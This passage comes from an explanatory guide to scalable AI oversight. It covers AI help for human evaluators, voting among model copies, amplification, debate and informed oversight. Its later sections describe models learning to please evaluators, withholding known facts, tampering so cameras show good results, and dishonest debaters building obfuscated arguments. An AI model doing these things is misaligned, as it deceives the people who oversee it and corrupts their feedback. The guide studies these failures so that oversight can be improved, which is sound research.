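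Another option is to show arguments for and against several answers without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people who reported illegal posts and had to choose the German legal provision each post broke. One group of 150 had no help, another 150 saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the other 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each person who got help received good advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another.

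| Accuracy | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against several options |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Evaluators did much better with the arguments when the advice was wrong, even though the wrong option came with the strongest case in its favour. When the advice was right, they did slightly better with the single suggestion, though the difference could be due to chance, and they were faster (a median of 204 seconds compared with 236).

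Which display is better therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong. If w is the share of items with wrong advice, the arguments lead to more correct answers overall when

74w + 82(1 − w) > 46w + 86.7(1 − w)

This is true when w is above about 0.14, or one item in seven. The exact figure applies only to this task, and the researchers planted the errors themselves. But the threshold shows why a display that works well across a whole dataset may be a poor choice for the hardest items, where the assistant makes more mistakes.

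### Sending people the items where the model is unsure

Jain and colleagues selected such hard items on purpose. In their method, confidence-based hybridization, the assistant labels a sentence if its confidence is above a threshold, and people judge the rest. With a threshold of 62%, people judged only 280 of the 1,918 sentences.

Across all 1,918, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, or on about 1,682 sentences. About 169 of those were among the 280, which leaves about 1,513 correct verdicts on the other 1,638. These stay the same whoever judges the 280. If those judges are right a fraction h of the time, the accuracy of the whole set is

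(1,513 + 280h) / 1,918

The researchers used the majority vote of several people on each sentence.

| Who judges the 280 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with search results and evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The formula gives 91.2% for the last row, and the difference is probably due to rounding. On the full set, the majority vote of unaided people was 80.6% accurate, lower than the assistant, and even with help people were no more accurate than it was. They improved the combined labels because they were more accurate than the assistant on the sentences where it was unsure.

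The 84.5% reflects voting as well as evidence. Individuals in that group were right 75.1% of the time, and combining their votes added more than nine points. Their votes also came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part, while the unaided votes came from the first round, so some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% could be due to practice. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

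The combined figure doesn't show how many of the assistant's mistakes go unchecked under routing. The assistant made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about, so more than half would pass into the labels without anyone checking them. A model trained on those labels could learn the assistant's confident errors, so it makes sense to have people check a random sample of the confident items as well.

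Confidence is also a poor guide for questions of value. In this system, high confidence means that the assistant's outputs agreed with one another, and in fact-checking the researchers could confirm that such answers were usually correct. If every output preferred cheaper fares to faster trains, that agreement would be no evidence of what the city's residents want.

### What changed when people had practised

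Jain and colleagues later ran another round with workers from the same pool, many of whom had done a lot of fact-checking by then. An unaided person's average accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 hard sentences, it was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the earlier test of ten conditions.

Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The labels, again combined by majority vote, followed the same pattern.

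| Help for people judging the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

All four still beat the assistant alone, so routing was still beneficial, but the help no longer was. This makes sense because people who are usually right gain less from a correct verdict and lose more from a wrong one. The assistant was unchanged and still right only about 60% of the time on these sentences.

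Despite this result, skilled people can benefit from help. This assistant mainly searched the web and collected quotations, which practised fact-checkers can do themselves. CriticGPT helped experienced programmers, perhaps because it pointed out problems they would not have looked for.

### Setting up the help

A sensible start is to show the evaluator the source passages that bear on the claim, with the full source one click away. A search based on the model's answer, like the one used by Irons and colleagues, tends to return passages that resemble the answer, so it could miss a passage that contradicts the answer. For long outputs, where people may not know where to look, the developer can add a few criticisms, each attached to the line it concerns. Showing more criticisms will help people catch more flaws, provided they have time to reject the false ones.

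The assistant's verdicts and confidence figures are the best things to withhold, especially on items sent to people because the model was unsure. Evaluators can see written explanations after they have opened the evidence. If the assistant is rarely wrong, withholding its verdict may cause more errors than it prevents, but the developer needs a set of items with known correct answers to measure how often it is wrong.

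Asking evaluators for their own judgement before showing any help makes them think about the item first. This technique, known as cognitive forcing, has reduced overreliance in earlier research. It also records what evaluators would have said alone, and without that record nobody can tell overreliance from ordinary error. However, every item then takes two judgements, and people may become attached to their first answer. It takes less work to give a random share of items to people without help and compare their results with those of people who had it.

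*EduPanel* (2026) describes a way to test the help while evaluators are using it. Twelve experts first scored teaching videos on their own. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points, which let them measure how often the experts caught these errors. They told the experts to verify the AI scores, but not that some were deliberately wrong. They also kept the average of the experts' first scores as a human standard that the AI system could not have influenced.

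The same method could work for transit designs, where the correct overall verdict is unknown. A developer could change the stated cost of a comparable tunnel in one subanswer and see whether the evaluator notices. The developer would have to keep any labels based on the altered figure out of the training data.

The developer should repeat these checks when the assistant changes, when the items get harder, and as evaluators gain experience. Each time, some evaluators need to work without help to provide a baseline for accuracy. If they are as accurate as those with help, the developer can remove the help and save the time spent reading it.

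## Keeping small errors from adding up

A verdict on a whole transit design depends on many smaller answers, any of which can be wrong. Suppose a question takes 100 steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Repetition can raise this a great deal. If three copies of the model attempt each step and the majority answer wins, the step fails only when at least two copies are wrong. Writing ε for the error rate of one attempt, the chance of that is

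3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

which is about 0.0003 when ε is 0.01. But this assumes that the copies make their mistakes independently. If half of the 1% consists of mistakes that every copy makes on the same step, the copies will agree on the wrong answer there, and extra votes won't help.

| Method | Chance that one step is right | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 99% | 37% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 99.97% | 97% |
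| Any number of votes, half of the error shared | At most 99.5% | At most 61% |

All three rows assume that a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at another more likely. The second row also assumes that two wrong attempts always give the same answer, which is the worst case for voting.

Some tasks depend more than others on every step being right. In the permutation puzzle, one wrong lookup leads to a wrong final answer unless a second mistake cancels it. For the transit designs, a 2% error in a tunnel's cost will rarely change which design is better, and H may notice an absurd figure.

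### Building a reliable system from unreliable copies

Amplification adds to the problem because H relies on more copies of X to answer harder questions. If H consults ten copies and each has a 1% chance of giving an answer that spoils the result, the combined answer is bad about 10% of the time. After a few rounds, failure could become almost certain.

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which uses a system that usually works to build a slower one that fails much less often. He was mainly concerned with copies of the original system that stop trying to help, rather than copies that miscalculate. In his scheme, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the slower system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

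If each copy has a chance ε of being bad, the chance that two or more of the three are bad is about 3ε². When only one is bad, the result depends on whether the two good copies can recognise a good proposal. If they do no better than chance, the system picks the bad proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate is about ε, the same as for a single copy.

Even if the good copies always recognise good proposals, the failure rate falls only if it is low at the start. If H consults ten of these groups of three, the combined answer fails about 30ε² of the time, which is lower than ε only if ε is below roughly 3%. A failure rate of 1% would fall to 0.3%, but a rate of 5% would rise to about 7%.

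Engineers have long made computers more reliable by repeating computations, but those computations usually have one correct answer, whereas open questions have many. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If copies with different good answers can't agree on one, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%.

On long tasks, three copies may each have a different sensible plan. If the group takes its first step from one copy's plan and that copy later fails, the others can't continue unless they know the plan. So the copies need to write a shared plan that any of them could follow. They also need to be about equally capable, since a much cleverer copy could win an argument even when it is wrong.

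Discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the question. Suppose a round of amplification adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of voting costs Δ in ability and divides the failure rate by R. Cancelling the extra failures from one round of amplification takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, so the system makes progress only if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

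Christiano thought this condition plausible but far from certain.

### Mistakes that the copies share

The scheme assumes that failures are random and could affect any copy on any question. But on some questions a model is wrong more often than it is right, and voting then makes errors more likely. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

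Shared mistakes are common in current models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means errors coincide only by chance and 1 means the underlying judgements are identical. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking a majority vote over three samples gave almost no benefit. Between open models from different developers, the correlation was still about 0.6.

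Li and Hai also give a formula for the error that remains even with infinitely many voters:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, a majority vote among an unlimited number of voters is still wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. The formula shows how quickly extra votes stop being useful, although it assumes that all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, which real models are not.

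A simple majority may also be the wrong rule. If accepting a faulty subanswer does more harm than rejecting a sound one, it makes sense to require more approvals. In Li and Hai's experiments, choosing the number of approvals based on the harm from each kind of error reduced errors, weighted by that harm, by about 13%, and allowing for shared errors brought the reduction to about 16%. When models share more mistakes on bad items than on good ones, approval by every model can even be weaker evidence than approval by most of them.

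### A million steps without a mistake

Repeated sampling of one model worked far better on a long puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

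The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the prompt for the next call. For each move, the system kept sampling replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

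pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

provided that p is above one half. For s steps in a row, this becomes

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

The researchers saw an error rate of roughly one in a thousand in replies of normal length. At that rate, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need few extra votes per move. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

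The formula works only if errors are mostly independent, and here they seem to have been. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. The researchers reduced the number of such moves by discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted, both signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still took 18 votes. In sample wrong replies for that move, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it took the bottom disk for the top one.

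The contrast with Li and Hai's results probably arises because the models made different kinds of mistakes. A model that can apply the rule for moving disks may occasionally slip but will usually get the move right on another try, whereas one that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the point about occasional slips. It gave models an explicit method for a version of the Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks, and found that a gradual build-up of small random errors fitted their failures better than a breakdown in reasoning did.

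The puzzle is also an easy case for amplification because the researchers knew in advance how to divide it correctly. They supplied the strategy, so the model never had to choose the steps. Each position has one correct next move under that strategy, and a program can check whether two replies match exactly. The researchers could also compute the correct answers for a sample of moves and use them to choose the model and the value of k before paying for the full run. For the transit designs, nobody has a list of correct subquestions, and two good accounts of a railway's social effects won't match word for word. A person or another model would have to judge whether they agree, and could get that wrong too.

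Meyerson and colleagues went slightly beyond this with multiplication. Models proposed ways to break up each problem, voted on the proposals, and voted again on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. That is encouraging, but each multiplication problem still has one correct answer and several standard methods for finding it.

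### When the same step keeps going wrong

A different puzzle showed the weakness of voting on isolated steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces must swap places along a row. The swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so n = 12 needs only 168. They again supplied the strategy and gave each move to a separate call.

Most moves were easy, but once n reached 12, OpenAI's o4-mini model got some moves wrong more than half the time. It usually lost a piece when copying out a long run of identical ones. With voting, the model solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11 but only 16% at n = 12. More votes could not fix this because the model kept choosing the same wrong answer, and later calls received only the resulting position, which gave them no way to notice the mistake.

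Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to derive a doubtful move again from a different starting point. Their system accepts a move if all the direct attempts at it agree. Otherwise, the model works out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and also from the position one move earlier. The system counts each longer attempt's answer for the doubtful move as a vote, and continues until one answer leads by three votes. This solved every puzzle at n = 11 and 56% at n = 12.

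The clearest example of why this works is a move that GPT-5.2 found hard. The model got the move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The model could make the move, and its failures came from how the system posed the question.

With this check, the system used more than four times as many tokens at n = 12 as it did with voting alone. The check also starts the longer attempts only when the direct attempts disagree. On the largest puzzles, direct attempts sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, so the researchers had to take up to 70 samples per move to make this less likely. The system never revises a move after accepting it.

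### Checks where the parts meet

The same idea can also apply to subanswers that are harder to compare than puzzle moves. H could check the cost of a tunnel by asking for its cost per kilometre and its length, then multiplying them, rather than repeating the original question. If the two totals differ widely, at least one is wrong. H could also ask one copy which design is cheaper and another which is more expensive. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts because a fixed wording can push every attempt towards the same mistake, although they did not need to do so for their puzzle.

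Another option is to use a different model for some of the attempts. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with mostly different moves. Given the correlation of 0.6 that Li and Hai reported, using a different model will probably catch some shared mistakes but miss many others, particularly on factual questions.

H also needs to be able to return "inconclusive", as in the 2018 puzzles. A rule that requires a lead of several votes similarly leaves a move undecided while the votes are close. On an open question the votes may stay close forever, so the designer needs to set a limit and decide what happens when it is reached. H could divide the question differently, ask for the source document or pass the item to a person with more time.

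None of these checks replaces an outside standard. Two methods of estimating a tunnel's cost can agree and still both be wrong if they rely on the same outdated price for concrete.

### Copies of inexact copies

The arithmetic of the 100 steps also applies across training rounds. In the permutation puzzle, each new level of difficulty needs two answers from the level below. Suppose X is right 99% as often as the combined system it copies, and the combined system is right only when both subanswers are. If aₙ is X's accuracy at level n, then

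a₁ = 0.99, and aₙ₊₁ = 0.99 × aₙ²

Over five levels, X's accuracy would fall from 99% to 97%, 93%, 86% and finally 73%. The last figure is 0.99³¹ because producing each top-level answer takes 31 distilled answers, including the final one.

In the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, however, X's accuracy fell only slightly with depth. One likely reason is that X learned from a very large number of examples. Random mistakes in the training answers follow no pattern, so a model that learns the general rule can ignore many of them.

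Distillation can reduce random errors but spread consistent ones, because consistent errors follow a pattern that X can learn as easily as the correct rule. If H always forgets to include maintenance when comparing costs, H' will learn to leave it out, and so will X. Every copy of X will then make the same omission in the next round, so a vote among them won't reveal it.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

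Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was less worried about inexact copies that get some answers wrong than about copies that lose their good intentions. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he accepts that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. He considers this the most interesting idea in the proposal because it avoids a problem he calls "X-and-only-X", where X is any property that is easy to check. A developer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does only that, and doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A faithful copy of an honest programmer would not add the hidden function.

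Nobody expects exact copies, so Yudkowsky asks, "How fast do we lose alignment guarantees as we move away from perfection?" (An aligned system tries to do what its users want.) He thinks the answer depends on how the copy differs from the original. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. But if people merely couldn't tell a copy apart from a human, there would be no guarantee about anything they can't detect.

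Making the copies more exact creates another problem. Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone is generally harder than outperforming them. For example, a program could beat a historical Go master long before it could imitate his play well enough to fool scholars. An AI system able to imitate people this closely would already be very powerful, and developers would have to trust it before the method had produced a trustworthy system.

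He calls a copy with an allowed degree of imperfection D a D-imitation. The next round imitates a whole system of D-imitations, again allowing imperfection D, and he calls the result a DD-imitation. This second copy would have to preserve the original people's good intentions and enough of their ability.

Comparing many untrusted predictors might expose the bad ones. Christiano had once suggested training up to a million predictors and testing them against real people wherever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take about 14 million samples, each a day of human thought, for each kind of bad predictor. Christiano guessed that far fewer would be enough, but he had already become pessimistic about large groups of predictors for other reasons.

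### Christiano's replies

Christiano accepted most of these difficulties and agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but he argued that the method does not depend on it. He wanted a more capable overseer, built by amplification, to examine the weaker system's reasoning as well as its output and detect actions chosen for their harmful effects. He also wanted techniques for finding situations where a system was especially likely to behave badly. With both in place, inexact copies would "mess up all over the place", but their mistakes would make them less capable without corrupting their intentions.

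He also thought that a system becomes misaligned because something in its training or reasoning pushes it that way, so he rejected the assumption that copies drift towards bad intentions by default. He planned to start with weak systems free of such pressures and combine them without adding any. Yudkowsky doubted this could work once the combined system understood things no single copy did, since a copy can't apply its good intentions to a plan it doesn't understand.

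Each of them named things that would change his mind. Yudkowsky would have become interested in using the method if he believed that

- AI systems able to produce D- and DD-imitations would arrive before other AI systems caused a catastrophe;
- both kinds of imitation would reliably preserve people's good intentions;
- the combined copies could do work important enough to reduce the danger from other AI, while remaining aligned as a whole;
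- developers could trust the imitating system, or combine untrusted ones, without needing millions of human samples or slowing the system down a millionfold.

Christiano said that a convincing argument against either the overseer or the techniques for finding bad behaviour would largely persuade him that his approach was doomed. He wanted to work with his critic to find simple tasks on which they disagreed, then run experiments to test whether small pieces of work can add up to deep understanding. In the comments, a defender of the approach expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, the same person thought they had not appeared and said progress was much slower than hoped.

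The later puzzle results show that a system can correct a very large number of small, random mistakes, which supports Christiano's case that imperfect copies can still be competent. They provide little evidence about the copies' intentions, because voting would not remove a harmful side effect that every copy produced.

### Symptoms to watch for

A developer can notice accumulating errors before knowing what caused them.

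| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as questions need more levels | Mistakes carried up from below | Supply trusted subanswers at one level and see whether the final answers recover |
| The whole task scores lower than its parts, as with the book summaries | Missing information, or good parts combined badly | Have someone judge the whole against the original material |
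| A later round does worse than an earlier one, as the last full-tree summariser did | The model has learned from its own mistakes, or its inputs have changed | Test both models on the same inputs, and return to the earlier one if it is better |
| Copies agree, but trusted answers show that they are wrong | A shared mistake | Reword the question, start from another point or use a different model |

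A whole task normally succeeds less often than each of its parts. If a task has ten parts, each is right 98% of the time, and all of them must be right, the whole should succeed about 82% of the time. A success rate of 60% would suggest a further problem, such as mistakes that occur only when the parts are combined.

To make these comparisons, the developer needs some questions with trusted answers at every level, from the cost of a finished tunnel to the record of a completed network. The developer has to keep these questions out of training.

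## When the assistant misleads the evaluator

Voting among copies of a model does little to correct a mistake that training has encouraged in all of them. Suppose a city asks a model to assess a rail tunnel, and the model's answer understates the cost. This could happen for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

| Why the evaluator was misled | In the tunnel example | What would help |
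|---|---|---|
| The assistant is wrong | It misread a price list | Repeated attempts, trusted answers |
| It has learned to please | Low estimates have won approval before | Rewards based on outcomes or ground truth |
| It leaves out something it knows | Its figures are right, but it doesn't mention a water main in the way | An evaluator who knows what the model knows |

The RLHF experiments described earlier showed models learning to please evaluators. A careful evaluator could catch the wrong answers this produces, since they contain something false. It is harder to notice that the assistant has left something out, because every statement on the screen can be true.

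Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an extreme version in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planning program picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model's predictions depend on the tampering, but a person who sees only the footage doesn't know about it.

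### True answers and a wrong reward

An example with invented figures shows how an omission can make the feedback inaccurate. A model proposes one of two tunnel routes, and a person scores the proposal. Crossing an old water main would add 50 million to the cost. The assistant truthfully tells the person that one in five routes in this district crosses a main, so the person subtracts 10 million from the benefit of every route. The model has learned from old maps which routes cross a main, but the assistant doesn't tell the person this.

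| Millions | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if there is no water main | 65 | 80 |
| Evaluator's score | 55 | 70 |
| Does the route cross a main? | No | Yes |
| Actual benefit | 65 | 30 |

The person gives route B the higher score, and training pushes the model towards similar proposals. More subanswers about fares or train speeds would not change this. The person would have to ask about this particular main, and they have no reason to do so.

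If the model had not seen the maps either, the same score would do much less harm. The person would still be wrong about route B, but 70 would be a fair estimate given what anyone knew, and the model could not exploit the error. Arbital's *Informed oversight* expresses this as a condition on the score: it must be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the model. Put simply, the model must not be able to predict which way the score is wrong. If S(y) is the score for a proposal y, U(y) is its real value, and E is the model's own expectation, then

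E[S(y)] = E[U(y)]

For route B, the model's estimates are a score of 70 and a value of 30, so the condition fails. Arbital notes that the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the model. For example, a brilliant editor may not recognise a plagiarised story if the model copied it from an obscure book the editor hasn't read.

### What the evaluator has to know

Christiano calls the task of meeting this condition "informed oversight". With help, the evaluator must be able to work out all the information the model has about how good its output is. The evaluator doesn't need to know about mains the model has no information on.

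Rejecting every proposal the evaluator doesn't fully understand would rule out some actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so a model trained under this rule would lose to one trained without it. People also can't tell which consequences they have failed to think of, so an evaluator can wrongly believe they understand a proposal, as the person who scored route B did.

The developer could also reward the model for explaining itself. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the evaluator's opinion of the action. In the example, the model gets 70 for proposing route B without mentioning the maps, and 65 for proposing route A and showing that it avoids the main. A bonus for explanations would have to exceed 5 to make the model prefer route A. The developer can't know that figure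 without knowing what the model is leaving out.

Christiano's concept of universality sets a general standard for the evaluator. His definition, in *Towards formalizing universality*, compares two sets of beliefs from the point of view of an observer. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E¹ for those of the assisted evaluator and E² for those of the model. The evaluator "dominates" the model if, for every bounded quantity X and any suitably simple information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

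E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

An evaluator dominates a model if an observer who hears both opinions always goes with the evaluator's. Here, the evaluator valued route B at 70, and the model, which had seen the maps, valued it at 30. An observer who knew this would believe the model, so this evaluator doesn't dominate the model. A universal evaluator would dominate every possible model if it had somewhat more computing power than the model.

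Christiano allows the definition to use any reasonable way of inferring the model's beliefs from its behaviour, because it can't rely on the model's reports, which may leave things out. For example, a chess program's moves may show that it treats a position as won for Black, even though it never states an opinion.

How hard it is to dominate a model depends on how it reaches its conclusions. Suppose a model has learned from training that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies, and reasons from that rule in a few logical steps. A tree of people like HCH could check that the rule explains the training data, conclude that it is probably true and follow the same steps. A model that simulates a room atom by atom is much harder to dominate. Its results may imply a great deal about Alice, who is in the room, but someone would first have to work out which atoms make up Alice.

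Christiano presented the definition as preliminary. It depends on the observer, so engineers could consider an evaluator universal while users with different knowledge disagree. He also thought none of the practical systems he listed, including versions of HCH, would be universal without a further mechanism.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even a completely open model may be unable to show the evaluator what is wrong with an answer. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after testing debate, in which two sides argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. People played both debaters and argued about physics questions. The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous, but they found no rule to stop what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate.

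Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic, which also works for the tunnel. Suppose the record of similar projects leaves no doubt that the tunnel will open late. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it will open on time can start with two statements:

1. The ground under the river is firm.
2. If the ground is firm, the tunnel will open on time.

In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The second statement is therefore false if the ground is firm, and the first is false if it isn't. Nobody has drilled, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Everyone knows that exactly one statement is false, but not which one.

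The debater can now defend each statement P in the same way. They pick an unrelated-looking claim B that has an even chance of being true, such as "the 1960s survey was careful", and replace P with two new statements: "if B, then P" and "if (if B, then P), then P". Both are true if P is true, but if P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The whole argument still contains one false statement, but it now has twice as many statements.

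| Times divided | Statements | Chance that a given one is false | Chance that checking 20 at random finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | Certain (both get checked) |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

Dividing a question normally helps H because H can follow the more doubtful part. Here, at every level, an honest assistant can say only that the two halves are equally doubtful. If H follows one branch through ten divisions, H has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false statement. Voting among copies of the model doesn't help either, because each copy correctly reports that the statement H has reached is 99.9% likely to be true.

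H can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano show less than half of an honest argument about physics, and that part already has around 30 statements. The two sides' largest disagreement about any final statement was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

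Honest arguments get so long partly because experts rely on concepts and instincts that laypeople lack. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own version is short. If the version people can judge took the square of the model's number of steps, 1,000 steps would become a million.

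Iterated amplification has the same problem. According to a reply in the comments on *Debate update*, it occurs when a question is divided into subquestions, some of which the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree with such subquestions can look just like a sound one unless somebody unpacks all of it.

The evidence comes from people arguing about physics, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. But they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that an argument can be trusted if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or if only a large number of flaws could overturn it. They believed many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

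### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover gives an answer and divides the argument for it into a few subclaims.
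2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim further, and the two continue in this way until they reach something a person can judge.

After each bet, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for the subclaim, p, with what its new probabilities for the parts imply. It draws a result m at random from the new probabilities, with m equal to 1 for true and 0 for false, and pays the prover

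rᵏ × a × (m − p)

Here a is 1 if the prover bet that p was too low and −1 if it bet that p was too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Since k counts down to zero and r is less than 1, later rounds are worth more. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces m. If the estimator first gives a probability of 0.7 and then gives probabilities for the parts that imply 0.9, a prover who bet "too low" gains 0.2 × rᵏ on average.

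Under these rules, the dishonest argument about the tunnel fails. The estimator can say that exactly one of the two opening statements is false and that each is equally likely to be. That matches the truth as far as anyone knows, so the prover has no bet better than a coin toss.

But a dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a sound argument. Suppose ten subclaims are all true and the conclusion needs all ten. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. This rejects the conclusion completely, although the probability given to each subclaim is only 10 points too low, and the prover gains little by challenging any of them.

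The protocol therefore requires the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that errors change the conclusion must be at most ρε, where ρ should be small. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

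They prove two results for a debate of d rounds. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator. And for every prover, including a dishonest one, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover who answers wrongly more often therefore earns less, even if its arguments are unstable and full of questions nobody can answer.

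Stability also determines how much training is needed. In an ordinary debate with five rounds and twelve subclaims per round, an opponent who picked branches at random would find a single flaw about once in 12⁵ (248,832) debates. If ρ is 4, the new protocol gives a useful signal after on the order of 4⁵ (1,024) debates.

The proof's guarantee is realistic only when each round has few subclaims, because the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It builds one by a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody could run in practice, so training would still have to find one.

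The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. If the prover has the right answer but only unstable arguments for it, the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, whose proofs often depend on every step, and keeping their protocol for claims supported by accumulating evidence. They leave open how to deal with consistent errors by the human judge, and with a prover that hides information in its choice of subclaims.

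A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly. The work is entirely theoretical, but it recommends that experiments give the two models different roles, ask for explicit probabilities and update the estimator several times for each update to the prover. Some researchers admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are, and were more interested in seeing experiments.

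### Measuring what the model leaves out

A model may be leaving out information if it can tell a bad answer from a good one but can't, or doesn't, say what is wrong with the bad one. Saunders and colleagues looked at this gap in their work on criticism, and it didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A developer could measure it with pairs of answers in which one is known to be flawed. The model first picks the better answer in each pair. Then a person does the same, using only the answers and the model's criticisms of them. If the model is right on 85 of 100 pairs and the person on 70, the criticisms failed to convey information that would have let the person get 15 more right.

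The gap doesn't show whether the model can't name the flaw or could but doesn't. The model may have noticed a specific mistake and not mentioned it, or it may know that something is wrong but not where, like the honest debater. It may also have picked up a pattern, such as flawed summaries tending to be shorter, that helps it choose without knowing of any flaw. A small gap is only mildly reassuring, because a model that ignored the water main both when choosing and when criticising would show no gap.

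### Partial remedies

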